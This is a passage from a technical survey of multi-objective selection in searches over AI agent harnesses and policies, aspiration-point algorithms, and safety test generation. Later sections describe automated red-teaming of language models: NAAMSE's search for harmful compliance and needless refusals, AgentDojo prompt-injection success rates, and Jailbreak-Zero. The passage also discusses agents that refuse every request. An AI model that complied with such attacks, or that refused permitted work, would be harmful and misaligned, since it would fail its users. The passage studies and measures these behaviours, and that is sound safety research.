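*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) searched over agent harnesses with accuracy, safety and token use as objectives. The coding agent Claude Code read earlier harnesses, their scores and records of their calls to the model, then made one structural change to the current best harness. The search tried about 100 harnesses for each of seven types of task, such as coding and fact verification, and about 25 for each of three safety domains. Each domain had 50 examples for the search and another 50 for the final test. The search ran the harnesses on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final test used 12 models.

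A new harness replaces the current one only if it improves the joint score

R = accuracy + safety − token penalty,

where one point of safety is worth one point of accuracy, and 1,000 tokens are also worth one point. Although the paper describes its search as multi-objective, this selection rule is a weighted sum with a single survivor. The objectives remain separate only in the information that Claude Code reads when it proposes a change.

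Refusing every request raises this safety score less than it raises the one in *AgentBreeder*. Half the score's weight goes to refusing unsafe requests and half to answering matched harmless ones. For instance, buying spirits is unsafe for a user with hepatitis but acceptable for most people. A harness that refused everything would score 0.5. By the same formula, Rosser and Foerster's refusing scaffold, with 95.2 on safety and 49.6 on helpfulness, would score 72.4 out of 100. Their safest scaffold from the reading-comprehension run, with 86.0 and 83.6, would score higher, at 84.8.

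Mukherjee and Tanjim compare the full system with versions that each lack one part and with an earlier method that searches only for accuracy.

| Search | Capability | Safety | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score | 0.539 | 0.781 | 0.481 |
| Joint score, only the total shown to Claude Code | 0.539 | 0.754 | 0.447 |
| Accuracy first, then tokens | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.425 |
| Joint score, no safety skill | 0.528 | 0.716 | 0.400 |
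| Accuracy only | 0.478 | 0.569 | 0.362 |

The joint search beats accuracy-only search by 0.119 in hypervolume, which Mukherjee and Tanjim interpret as the value of searching over several objectives. But each search's hypervolume is computed from 12 points, one for each test model, and each point is an average over all domains. The hypervolume therefore does not measure the range of trade-offs among candidates. A search can score well with one good harness per domain, even if it gives a decision maker no alternatives.

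The joint search also used more tokens to evaluate harnesses (9.2 million, against 2.7 million for the accuracy-only search), and its instruction files listed common failures from accuracy-only runs. The results are good evidence that the whole system produces safer harnesses than a search that ignores safety, but not that the choice of objectives explains all of the improvement.

### What the variants isolate

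When Claude Code was shown only the total score, under the same acceptance rule, capability stayed at 0.539 but safety fell from 0.781 to 0.754. This suggests that separate scores and detailed records can help even when proposals are accepted or rejected using a weighted sum. Both were removed at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

The staged version first raises accuracy subject to safety. It then cuts tokens, accepting a change only if accuracy stays within 2 points and safety does not fall. This resembles selection with floors, and it did worse than the joint score on all three objectives, using 667 tokens per example instead of 572. Mukherjee and Tanjim explain that the first stage produces a structure that uses many tokens, such as a draft followed by a check, and the second stage can only trim it. If so, the problem is the order of the stages, and a search that applied the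 same floors from the start might avoid it.

Removing the safety skill, a file of rules about permitted code and output formats, lowered the safety score from 0.781 to 0.716. Most of the loss was in the domain on physical harm, where the score fell from 75.5 to 63.1 percent. In a separate test on the same domain, Mukherjee and Tanjim emptied both the safety skill and the file of domain advice. This raised the harness's combined score for accuracy, safety and tokens from 0.712 to 0.855. According to them, the files had steered the search towards a weaker strategy.

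These two results are hard to reconcile. The paper's error estimates reflect differences between test models, not variation between repeated runs of the same search. With about 25 harnesses per safety domain, one lucky proposal could make a large difference. Repeated searches would show whether the safety skill reliably helps.

On two tasks, the weighted sum also led the joint search to a harness that was less accurate and used more tokens than the accuracy-only harness. On recognising names in text, the joint search's harness had an accuracy of 56.2 percent and used 633 tokens per example, while the accuracy-only harness had 68.6 percent and used 408. On multiple-choice questions, the joint search's harness had 57.8 percent and used 783 tokens, while the accuracy-only harness had 69.8 percent and used 359. Mukherjee and Tanjim describe the loss on names as a deliberate trade of accuracy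 for lower token use, but the harness used more tokens. Even saving all 633 tokens would raise the joint score by only as much as 0.6 points of accuracy.

Mukherjee and Tanjim tried eight ways of combining the scores, including a count of Pareto dominance, and the joint search came first under all of them on the seven main tasks and three safety domains. On seven public benchmarks, it ranked between first and third. A second language model that judged the safety responses agreed closely with the first judge.

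### Rules compared and rules left out

The table lists the comparisons in which selection was the main difference, together with the earlier test of GEPA's rule for choosing parents.

| Rules | Candidates | Objectives | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II with archive, SMS-EMOA, MOEA/D | Adapters | 3 | Coverage of 82.5, 78.2 and 76.9 percent | No archive described for the last two |
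| NSGA-II with and without crowding distance | Adapters | 3 | Coverage of 82.5 and 70.0 percent | Coverage may describe the whole archive |
| Greedy hypervolume, crowding distance | Gating networks | 2 | Hypervolume of 0.807 and 0.786 on LLaMA-2-7B | One task |
| Joint weighted sum, accuracy then tokens | Harnesses | 3 | Safety of 0.781 and 0.735 | No repeated searches reported |
| Best on each example, best average, top four | Prompts | 1 | Gains of 12.44, 6.05 and 5.11 points | No conflict between objectives |

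These results favour keeping varied candidates over keeping only the current best, and they suggest that an archive can matter as much as the rule for thinning the population. They provide little evidence on how the main rules compare. The two experiments that compare crowding distance with hypervolume favour different rules. NSGA-II with an archive beat SMS-EMOA on adapters, while greedy hypervolume beat crowding distance on gating networks. The archive could explain the first result, and the choice of measure could explain part of the second.

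None of the searches in the table used NSGA-III, SPEA2, outranking or an aspiration point to choose survivors, and none learned from a person's comparisons during the run. None used constraint-domination with a safety floor either, although it requires only a small change to NSGA-II and would address the candidates that refuse too much. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with an equal-weight sum, but for choosing among an agent's runs on a single query.

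The harness search would be a practical place to fill some of these gaps, since evaluating all its candidates took 9.2 million tokens, not counting Claude Code's own use. An experiment could compare a weighted sum, NSGA-II, and NSGA-II with a safety floor, running each several times with the same proposer, instructions, budget and archive.

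## Whether stated preferences steer what is kept

A decision maker can apply a preference before a search as fixed weights, during it as an aspiration point or a series of comparisons, or after it as a choice from an archive. The timing can change the result even if the preference stays the same. Suppose the decision maker wants at least 75 percent of attacks resisted, and selection can keep only three of the six configurations. If selection applies this minimum, it keeps B, C and D. If NSGA-II selects without it, A, D and F survive, and applying the minimum afterwards leaves only D, which refuses half of all benign requests. If an archive has kept the whole first front, applying the minimum afterwards leaves B, C and D again.

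Among experiments on language models, those of Jiang and colleagues come closest to comparing the three times at which a preference can be applied. One of their searches used fixed weights, another drew new weights at every step, and a third, their own method MOAE (Multi-Objective Agent Evolution), applied most of the preference at the end.

### One pool of runs

MOAE evolves an execution policy, which is a short set of instructions on planning, using tools, checking results and stopping. The model and its tools stay unchanged. A candidate is a policy and the complete run it produced on the user's request. The task score is the weighted share of the request's constraints that the final plan satisfies. The safety objective is 1 minus the risk, which rises when text from an untrusted tool result influences the agent's planning, actions or answer. The third objective is trajectory quality.

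The search starts with one run of the default policy. In each of two generations, it picks one parent for each of the three objectives from the archive of non-dominated runs. The task parent has the highest task score, and the other two parents must have task scores within 0.02 of it. An evaluator lists each parent's faults, a language model rewrites the policy to fix them, and the agent runs the new policy from scratch. The search takes seven runs in total.

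Jiang and colleagues show the scores for one request, a three-day family trip from Columbus to Newark for at most $1,200.

| Run | Task | Trajectory | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 0.650 | 0.937 | 0.900 |
| First generation, aimed at task | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.230 |
| First generation, aimed at trajectory | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| First generation, aimed at safety | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.300 |
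| Second generation, first run | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.230 |
| Second generation, second run | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.300 |
| Second generation, third run | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.200 |

After the first generation, the archive held the runs aimed at task and trajectory, both of which dominate the run aimed at safety. The task run had a higher equal-weight sum than the trajectory run, 2.692 to 2.646, so selection by that sum would have favored it as a parent. MOAE also used the trajectory run as a parent. The trajectory run's child added a final check of the total cost, satisfied every constraint and brought the risk back down to 0.230.

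The deployment rule discards runs that are worse than the initial one on task or safety, then picks the one with the best trajectory quality. Two runs tie at 0.980, and the rule chooses the first because it is safer. The rule considers all seven runs, but considering only the archive would give the same result, because a run that dominates another meets every minimum the other meets and ranks above it under any order of priorities. The archive therefore affects the result only through the choice of parents. On the model Gemma-4-31B-it, removing the archive reduced the average gain in task score from 0.096 to 0.087 and the average drop in risk from 0.096 to 0.079.

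Limiting each request to seven runs gives up some of the possible gain in task score to save time. In a test with up to 25 runs, the first seven achieved about 79 percent of the total gain. Each request still took about ten minutes on Gemma, and for 79 of 180 requests the rule returned the initial run, so the other six did not change the answer.

### Late choice and fixed weights

Jiang and colleagues applied three preferences to the same pools of runs on Gemma. They also repeated the Weighted-Sum search with different weights. The "task-heavy" and "safety-heavy" searches each put half the total weight on the named objective. The table gives averages over 180 travel requests.

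| When the preference acts | Preference | Task | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Task-heavy weights | 0.814 | 0.236 |
| Before the search | Equal weights | 0.792 | 0.207 |
| Before the search | Safety-heavy weights | 0.742 | 0.142 |
| After the search | Task first | 0.871 | 0.247 |
| After the search | Balanced (the deployment rule) | 0.844 | 0.208 |
| After the search | Safety first | 0.650 | 0.063 |

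Preferences steered the result in the intended direction whether they were applied early or late. Applying them late gave a wider range of results, partly because putting safety first is a stronger demand than giving it half the weight. The balanced choice had almost the same risk as equal weights, and its task score was 0.052 higher.

None of the three late choices beats the safety-heavy weights on both measures. But a user could get close to that compromise by applying the safety-first rule to a random 45 percent of requests and the balanced rule to the rest. The average risk would be about 0.143 and the average task score 0.757, compared with 0.142 and 0.742 for the safety-heavy weights.

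Late choice also costs less when preferences change, since each new set of weights requires another search of about 400,000 tokens per request.

The comparison has a flaw that favours MOAE. Weighted-Sum rejects any run whose total does not exceed its parent's and makes its final choice only from the accepted runs, while MOAE chooses from all seven. Weighted-Sum could include the rejected runs in its final choice without any extra runs, since they are already complete. Testing that version would show whether fixed weights select the wrong parents or merely discard useful results.

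The next table covers all three models and adds two search methods. Best-of-7 runs the default policy seven times without evolving it. MOCHA-Select draws random Chebyshev weights at each step, so the preference varies without anyone stating it. All the search methods use the same deployment rule.

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B: task / risk | Gemma-4-31B-it: task / risk | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: task / risk |
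|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 0.493 / 0.533 | 0.748 / 0.304 | 0.631 / 0.275 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.557 / 0.369 | 0.816 / 0.280 | 0.705 / 0.244 |
| Weighted-Sum | 0.546 / 0.391 | 0.792 / 0.207 | 0.643 / 0.280 |
| MOCHA-Select | 0.557 / 0.347 | 0.817 / 0.193 | 0.642 / 0.271 |
| MOAE, balanced | 0.585 / 0.400 | 0.844 / 0.208 | 0.726 / 0.179 |

MOAE has the highest task score on every model, but the risk ranking varies by model. MOCHA-Select has the lowest risk of these methods on Qwen3 and Gemma, and MOAE has the lowest on DeepSeek. On Qwen3, even Best-of-7 and Weighted-Sum have lower risk than MOAE. On DeepSeek, Best-of-7, which uses seven independent runs, has a higher task score and lower risk than both weighted methods.

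### Noise and grading

The averages in the table have no confidence intervals, and some of the gaps may be due to chance. On DeepSeek, for example, Weighted-Sum's risk is 0.280, higher than the base agent's 0.275, even though the deployment rule excludes runs riskier than the initial one. This could happen if each method had separate initial runs.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that several intervals overlap for their measures of the search itself. One measure is the share of requests for which at least one new run improved on the initial run in all three objectives. This share was 13.9 percent (25 requests) for MOAE and 9.4 percent (17 requests) for Weighted-Sum.

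In repeat runs with three random seeds on a fixed set of test requests, MOAE had a higher task score than MOCHA-Select (0.879 to 0.819) and slightly higher risk (0.174 to 0.168), but the intervals for the differences in task score and safety mostly included zero. The text reports a lead of 0.034 in trajectory quality, but the averages, 0.991 and 0.988, differ by 0.003.

The same evaluator guides the rewriting, picks the final run and grades it. As a check, Jiang and colleagues rescored the runs with an evaluator that the search had not used. It agreed with 85.6 percent of the final choices and measured gains over the base agent of 0.088 in task score and 0.087 in risk, slightly below the original 0.096 for each. They also rescored Weighted-Sum but report only MOAE's gains over the base agent, so it is unclear whether MOAE still outperforms fixed weights under the second evaluator.

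AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, is another independent test. On Qwen3, attacks succeeded in six of 64 cases against the base agent, five against Best-of-7 and none against MOAE. With no successes in 64 independent cases, the true success rate against MOAE could still be as high as 4.6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

On a larger set of 200 test requests, the base agent had a task score of 0.781 and a risk of 0.281. Best-of-7, which samples seven runs and chooses among them, reached 0.852 and 0.194, and MOAE reached 0.861 and 0.181. Best-of-7 therefore achieved almost nine-tenths of MOAE's improvement on both measures without any evolution.

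Even MOAE fixes some preferences before the search. Its measure of trajectory quality is a weighted sum, with 30 percent for valid tool use, 30 percent for consulting the required sources, 25 percent for evidence and 15 percent for avoiding wasted steps. Changing these weights left 91.7 percent of the final choices unchanged, but that test rescored existing runs without repeating the search, so it could not show how different weights would have changed which parents were selected.

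### Aspiration points on test problems

The evidence on steering during a search comes mostly from mathematical problems. In *Does Preference Always Help?*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2019) compared six algorithms that use an aspiration point with three that do not: NSGA-III, MOEA/D and IBEA, which selects by a pairwise measure of quality. The problems had two to ten objectives. They placed the aspiration point on the front, beyond it or short of it, and near either the middle or an end. They ran each algorithm 31 times and measured how close its best solution came to the point and how well its solutions covered the preferred region.

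With two objectives, steering did not reliably improve coverage of the preferred region, because the ordinary algorithms could cover the whole front. Some steered algorithms did find a single solution closer to the point. Their advantage became clearer with more objectives, because a fixed number of solutions had to cover a larger front.

The share of candidates that fall in the preferred region shrinks quickly as objectives are added. Suppose the region spans a fifth of the front in each direction. A front with m objectives has m − 1 directions, so out of 100 evenly spread candidates, about 20 would fall in the region with two objectives and about four with three. With ten objectives, about one candidate in two million would fall in it.

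Results also depended on how the algorithm used the point. R-NSGA-II, PBEA (a version of IBEA) and MOEA/D-NUMS, which shifts MOEA/D's weight vectors towards the point, did best. g-NSGA-II, which uses g-dominance, and R-MEAD2, which keeps moving its weight vectors during the run, usually did worse than the ordinary algorithms.

Most of the steered algorithms had trouble with unrealistic aspirations. In one test, all three objectives were minimised and the front was part of the sphere f₁² + f₂² + f₃² = 1. The aspiration point was (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2), which is better than any attainable value on every objective. R-NSGA-II and two other algorithms ended up on the boundary of the front, while g-NSGA-II and PBEA spread over most of it.

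The geometry helps explain R-NSGA-II's behaviour. The squared distance from the aspiration point to a solution on this front is

1.12 + 0.4(f₁ + f₂ + f₃),

which is 1.81 at the centre of the front and 1.52 at each corner. A corner solution has the best value on two objectives and the worst on the third. A decision maker who asks for the best of everything can therefore get a specialist, because ordinary distance favours the corners of a concave front. The achievement function would choose the centre, where the largest shortfall is 0.78 instead of 1.2.

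Li and colleagues also tested whether revising the aspiration point helps. They used stock data from 58 companies to choose investment portfolios based on three or five objectives, and set three aspiration points in succession. The first was too ambitious, and the steered algorithms did about as well as the ordinary ones. R-NSGA-II and PBEA came much closer to the second point, which was more realistic, and close to the third. MOEA/D-NUMS responded poorly, perhaps because the objectives had very different scales.

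The measured improvement comes partly from the revision, because each new point also changed the target used for grading. The researchers acted as the decision maker, so the test shows that some algorithms can follow a revised point, but not whether a person would revise it well.

### How steering can speed up or mislead a search

Mathematical proofs show more clearly when steering helps. In *Towards Running Time Analysis of Interactive Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, Lu, Bian and Qian (2023) compared NSGA-II with a version of R-NSGA-II that fills the last places in its population only by distance to the aspiration point. The point lies on the Pareto front, and the search ends when it finds a candidate whose scores match the point exactly.

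On OneMinMax with strings of n bits, both algorithms need at most on the order of Nn log n evaluations on average, where N is the population size. For NSGA-II, the proof again requires a population at least four times the size of the front, or 164 for 40 bits. R-NSGA-II always keeps the string closest to the target, so it can work with a population of one. In experiments, it was faster than NSGA-II even when both had the same population size.

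A second problem, OneJumpZeroJump, has a gap that the search can cross only by flipping k particular bits at once. R-NSGA-II gathers its whole population at the edge of the gap nearest the target, so every member has a chance to cross. The bound on the average number of evaluations falls from the order of Nnᵏ for NSGA-II to nᵏ.

On a third problem, steering leads the search away from its target. OneMinMax normally scores a string by its number of zeros and its number of ones. Lu and colleagues changed the scores of the all-zeros string to (−n, 2n) and used them as the aspiration point. Adding ones to any other string lowers its first score and raises its second, which brings its scores closer to that point. R-NSGA-II therefore selects strings with more and more ones, moving away from the all-zeros string.

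To reach the target, R-NSGA-II usually has to flip at least a quarter of the n bits at once, so it needs at least on the order of n^(n/4) evaluations, or about 10¹⁶ for 40 bits. NSGA-II needs only on the order of Nn log n evaluations, even though it spreads in both directions.

The problem is artificial, but R-NSGA-II was also much slower than NSGA-II on NK-landscapes, which were not designed to mislead it. The version of R-NSGA-II tested lacked the usual step of grouping near-identical solutions, which might have preserved some of the diversity it needed. Lu and colleagues conclude that a search should combine preferences with some protection for diversity.

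Agent searches could have similar problems. A scaffold might need a separate checking step to become both safe and capable, but the first version of that step could lower every score. A search that kept only candidates near the aspiration point would then discard the scaffold before the step could be improved. Mukherjee and Tanjim's staged harness search may have had a related problem, since its accuracy-first stage settled on a structure that the next stage could only trim.

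### Steering with an archive

Archiving every non-dominated candidate preserves the results of a search without changing how the search proceeds. Tanabe tested this with six steered algorithms on four types of problem, each with two to six objectives. He compared three sets of solutions from the same runs: the final population, an evenly spread selection from the archive, and a selection of archived solutions near the aspiration point.

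For R-NSGA-II, the selection near the point was significantly better than the final population in 19 of 20 cases and tied in the other. It was better than the evenly spread selection in 17 cases and never significantly worse. On one three-objective problem, the average distance from the preferred region to the nearest solution was 0.125 for the final population, 0.028 for the evenly spread selection and 0.011 for the selection near the point.

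These results support using the preference again after a steered search. They do not show whether steering was necessary, because Tanabe did not test an ordinary algorithm with the same archive. He found that steered algorithms also produced non-dominated solutions far from the preferred region. Those solutions would be useful to someone who later changed the aspiration point.

The archive also reduces the need for a large population, because the population no longer has to store the final choices. With 1,000 evaluations, the best population size was between 8 and 40 for all six algorithms, whether there were two, four or six objectives. With 50,000 evaluations and two objectives, the best size for R-NSGA-II rose to 200. Most AI searches are closer to the smaller budget; Guo and colleagues' adapter search, for example, evaluated about 1,600 candidates.

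### Decision makers who change their minds

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the preferences. According to *ParetoChat* (2026), real decision makers often describe what they want in words that depend on the context, whereas optimisation systems require precise numbers.

*Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014) argues for letting people specify their preferences gradually during the search. Seeing actual solutions gives them realistic expectations. A good method should help them develop their preferences and should tolerate inconsistent statements.

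But a steered search also determines what people see next. Suppose the decision maker prefers B to C, and the search assumes a weighted sum. As the earlier calculation showed, A, B and F then survive, and none of them resists more than 80 percent of attacks. Someone who sees only these three may think 80 percent is the practical limit and never ask for 90, although C had already reached it. With an archive, C could be shown again.

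Anchoring is the pull of an initial piece of information on a person's judgment. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes an online experiment in which people estimated bus arrival times. The strength of anchoring varied with the penalties for taking longer and for being wrong, and incentives could reduce it. This suggests that hurried answers during a search may be more anchored than careful ones. However, participants estimated single numbers rather than judging trade-offs between objectives.

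*Introducing Interactions in Multi-Objective Optimization of Software Architectures* (2023) is more closely related. It had 14 participants explore designs for a software system, including 12 doctoral students, most of whom had little industry experience. The researchers computed all the designs beforehand to save time, so the sessions could show how people explore alternatives, but not whether answers given during the search would have led to better designs.

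For people with stable preferences, comparisons during the search can work well. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, fitted a decision tree to pairwise choices and used it in the survival step of NSGA-II and NSGA-III. Their method was better than two other preference-learning methods at finding the decision maker's favourite solution, but its final population was slightly worse on average. It therefore suits someone who wants one system better than someone who wants several to choose from. The decision maker can also see from the tree which objectives drive their choices and correct any that were inferred wrongly. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (2024) addresses preferences that change during the search.

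Recent work uses language models to make preferences easier to state. In *ParetoChat*, several language-model agents turn a person's remarks into a series of single-objective problems, which a separate optimiser solves. *LAPPI* (2025) also uses a language model for this purpose. In both, the person still makes the decisions. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) instead proposes a language-model framework for the selection itself.

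A language model could compare all 496 pairs of systems in a population of 32 on a person's behalf, which few people would do themselves. Its choices would need to be checked against the person's own, especially on pairs where safety and usefulness conflict. Checking only that the model's choices are consistent would not be enough, because it could consistently prefer the wrong system.

### Choosing when to apply a preference

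Early steering helps most when there are many objectives, each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation, and the decision maker already knows roughly what is attainable. An unsteered search may then leave no candidates in the preferred region to choose from afterwards. The preference should also be stable, because if it changes, a search that has ignored part of the front may have to start again.

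Choosing after the search suits searches with few objectives and enough storage to keep the whole Pareto front. It is also better when several people will use the same results, since a hospital and a software firm could choose different systems from one archive. According to *Proposition of the Interactive Pareto Iterated Local Search Procedure* (2008), it lets the decision maker do other work during the run, whereas an interactive search requires them to be present. This matters for agent searches that take hours or days.

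MOAE's form of late choice requires repeated runs for every request, so it is unsuitable when speed matters or when a run has irreversible effects, such as sending a payment. A search that evolves one reusable agent before deployment avoids these repeated runs, but it cannot choose a different compromise for each request unless it keeps several agents available.

Designers can also combine the two by using a broad preference to guide the search, reserving some places for varied candidates, and keeping every non-dominated candidate in an archive. With a safety floor of 75 in the example, the population would be B, C and D, while the archive would also hold A and F. If the decision maker later accepted a floor of 60 for a low-risk use, A and F would still be available.

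## Selection when the search produces safety tests

The algorithms described so far evolve AI systems, but they can also evolve the tests while the system stays fixed. Each candidate is then a test case, such as a traffic scenario for a self-driving car or a request to a language model, and it scores well if the system fails badly on it.

Besides severity, testers want realism, because developers may ignore a failure that could never happen in use. They also want variety, because fifty versions of one failure lead to a single repair, and they want the tests to cover every part of the system or every kind of risk.

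These goals conflict. Extreme conditions can produce severe failures, but they make a test less realistic. Once a search has found one severe failure, the easiest way to find more is to make small changes to the same test, which adds no variety. Suppose a search against configuration B has found four tests:

| Test | Severity | Realism | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 95 | 40 | Deletes a customer's files |
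| T2 | 93 | 38 | Deletes a customer's files |
| T3 | 60 | 90 | Reveals a home address |
| T4 | 50 | 85 | Sends a payment twice |

On severity and realism, T1 dominates T2 and T3 dominates T4. Discarding T2 loses nothing, but discarding T4 would lose the only test that reveals the double payment. Selection therefore has to count variety too. How much variety a test adds depends on the other tests in the archive, so T4 would add little if another test already revealed the same failure.

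When the search produces safety tests, the whole front or archive is the product, because developers can run every test they have. With AI systems, a decision maker eventually picks one or a few members of the front to deploy.

Many test objectives stand in for what testers want. *Many Objective Test Suite Generation* deals with software that has many versions. Testers can't know in advance which versions will reveal faults, so they choose versions by measures known to relate to likely effectiveness or resource use. Resource use can also conflict with coverage. In *Testing with fewer resources*, Grano, Laaber and colleagues (2019) describe an early attempt to balance the number of program branches tested against the memory the tests use.

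### One objective for each branch

A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a condition, and branch coverage is the share of branches that at least one test executes. Older search methods aimed at one branch at a time or combined all branches into a single score for a whole set of tests. Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella made every branch a separate objective in *Reformulating Branch Coverage as a Many-Objective Optimization Problem*. Their algorithm, MOSA (many-objective sorting algorithm), extends NSGA-II.

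Each objective is a test's distance from a branch, so lower is better. For example, a program might check whether a equals 100 and, only if it does, whether b equals 50. A test with a = 90 misses the first condition by 10, and one with a = 97 misses it by 3. Each miss d is scaled to d / (d + 1), which keeps it below 1 and gives distances of 0.91 and 0.75. Branches behind the first condition are one step further away, which adds 1, so the distances to the branch where b equals 50 are 1.91 and 1.75.

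Real programs can have hundreds or thousands of branches, and with that many objectives almost every test is non-dominated. MOSA can still rank the tests because testers don't need compromises between objectives. Configuration B was valuable because it did fairly well on everything, but a test that comes fairly close to two new branches without executing either does not belong in the finished set.

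MOSA therefore adds a preference criterion. For each branch that no test has executed yet, it picks the test that comes closest to executing it, or the shorter test if two are equally close. These tests form the first front, and MOSA sorts the rest by dominance. Once a test executes a branch, that branch stops being an objective, and an archive keeps the shortest test found for it. If 300 branches remain, the criterion needs only the lowest distance for each, and one test may be closest to many of them. GEPA chooses parents similarly, favouring the prompts with the best score on each example.

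Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella (2018) present the successor, DynaMOSA, in *Automated Test Case Generation as a Many-Objective Optimisation Problem with Dynamic Selection*. It also ignores branches that the search cannot reach yet. In the example, it would leave out both branches of the check on b until some test makes a equal 100. This loses no information, because until then the distance to either branch is exactly 1 more than the distance to the first condition, so all three objectives rank the tests in the same order.

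The 2018 study compared DynaMOSA with MOSA and two versions of the whole-suite approach on 346 Java classes. The whole-suite approach evolves sets of tests using a combined score. One measure was the number of mutants killed. A mutant is a copy of the program with a small deliberate fault, and a test kills it by exposing the fault.

| Compared with | Measure | Classes where DynaMOSA did better | Average gain |
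|---|---|---|---|
| Whole suite with archive | Branches covered | 28% | 8% |
| Whole suite with archive | Mutants killed | 27% | 11% |
| Whole suite without archive | Statements covered | 51% | 11% |
| MOSA | All three measures | 19% | 8% |

Separate objectives clearly helped on some classes, but on more than 70 percent of classes DynaMOSA did not beat the combined score with an archive. DynaMOSA's gain over MOSA shows that choosing which objectives to consider at each stage also matters. Branch coverage is also limited as a safety measure, because a test can execute a faulty branch without triggering the fault.

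### Driving systems

Tests of self-driving systems usually run in a simulator and look for dangerous behaviour as well as untested code. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) looked for failures caused by features interfering with each other, such as cruise control overriding emergency braking. Their objectives combined code coverage with measures aimed at such conflicts. On two versions of an industrial self-driving system, they found more than twice as many of these failures with the combined objectives as with standard objectives based on either coverage or closeness to failure.

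Simulations take a lot of computation. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a many-objective method called SAMOTA, which reduces this by using surrogate models to guide the search towards critical scenarios. Surrogate models approximate the simulator's results with much less computation, but if one wrongly predicts that a scenario is safe, the search may never simulate it.

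*An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model to the search. Its method, µMOEA, has two objectives. Criticality is the closest the car comes to a safety violation during a scenario, and diversity is the average distance between a scenario's trajectories and those of earlier scenarios.

GPT-4 writes the first generation of scenarios from a description of what a scenario contains, the permitted values and some feasible examples. The method therefore handles realism through instructions and limits and does not score it separately. During the search, scenarios with better scores are more likely to undergo crossover, and those with worse scores are more likely to mutate. If the best scenarios stay the same for several generations, GPT-4 writes new ones from examples that did and did not cause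 violations. The method sends back any that are too similar to earlier scenarios.

Tian and colleagues tested µMOEA on Baidu's driving system Apollo, in a simulator with a map of San Francisco. They compared it with MOSAT, an earlier method based on NSGA-II, and with two reduced versions of µMOEA. Each run lasted 24 hours. They sorted the violations into types according to which operations in Apollo's modules had gone wrong.

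| Search | Scenarios per run | Violations | Scenarios per violation | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µMOEA | 3,756 | 313 | 12 | 10 |
| µMOEA, random first generation | 3,922 | 308 | 12.7 | 10 |
| µMOEA, no later scenarios from GPT-4 | 3,352 | 138 | 24.3 | 6 |
| MOSAT | 3,541 | 57 | 62 | 6 |

GPT-4's later scenarios added the most variety. Without them, the search found six types instead of ten. Having GPT-4 write the first generation mainly saved time at the start. The search found its first violation in 11 minutes, compared with 39 minutes from a random start, although a second comparison in the paper gives µMOEA's time as 7 minutes.

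The version without later scenarios found more than twice as many violations as MOSAT but the same number of types, so the number of violations is a poor measure of their variety. The experiment also leaves the effect of the selection rule unclear, because every version of µMOEA kept the adaptive selection and MOSAT differs from µMOEA in several other ways.

The diversity objective also has a weakness, because average distance from earlier scenarios can reward repetition. Suppose three earlier scenarios lie at 0 on a line and a fourth lies at 10. A new scenario at 10 repeats the fourth but scores 7.5, while a new scenario at 5 resembles none of them and scores only 5. Using distance to the nearest earlier scenario would give scores of 0 and 5, which is closer to what a tester means by variety.

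### Harmful compliance and needless refusal

An agent that refuses everything would be rated secure by a search that looks only for harmful answers. *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) therefore also searches for needless refusals, starting from about 128,000 adversarial requests and 50,000 benign ones.

Language-model judges rate each response on two four-step scales, one for how far the agent complied and one for how harmful the response was. The final score runs from 0 to 100, and a high score always means a bad failure. For adversarial requests, the score is the sum of 25 to 75 points for compliance and −20 to 30 points for harm, limited to the range from 0 to 100. A safe refusal scores 5, and full compliance with harmful content scores 100. For benign requests, the method subtracts a similar sum from 100, so a fully helpful answer scores 0 and a refusal scores 80.

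Pai and colleagues checked the scoring on two artificial agents:

| Agent | Adversarial requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 4.5 | 79.9 |
| Always agrees to help | 69.1 | 7.71 |

Each agent does badly on one kind of request, as it should. But averaging the columns gives 42.2 for the agent that always refuses and 38.4 for the one that always agrees, so the second looks slightly better. The order reverses if adversarial requests make up more than about 53 percent of the tests. Reporting the two scores separately keeps the mix of requests from affecting the comparison.

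Leaks of personal data have little effect on the score. A leak multiplies the harm points by 1.1, which adds at most 3 points. If the judge rates an answer to an adversarial request as otherwise harmless, the harm points fall from −20 to −22, so the leak makes the agent look slightly safer.

*NAAMSE* also has no objective for variety. When a request reaches the maximum score, the search moves to a different part of its collection so that it doesn't keep producing versions of the same request.

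The choice of judge can change how the searches rank. In a ten-step run against Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same model as judge, the full search had an average score of 79.76. Altering requests without exploring the collection averaged 54.79, and exploring without altering averaged 42.86. When Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was the judge, the averages were 61.83, 19.83 and 40.18, in the same order. The full search still came first, but the other two changed places. Each average comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

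### Coverage, variety and fidelity

*Jailbreak-Zero* defines harmful content by written safety policies rather than a list of examples. It evaluates a set of tests on four objectives: the share that succeed, coverage of risks, variety of meaning, and fidelity to a desired distribution of requests. The paper analyses the trade-offs between these objectives and provides controls for moving along the Pareto front without retraining the model that writes the tests.

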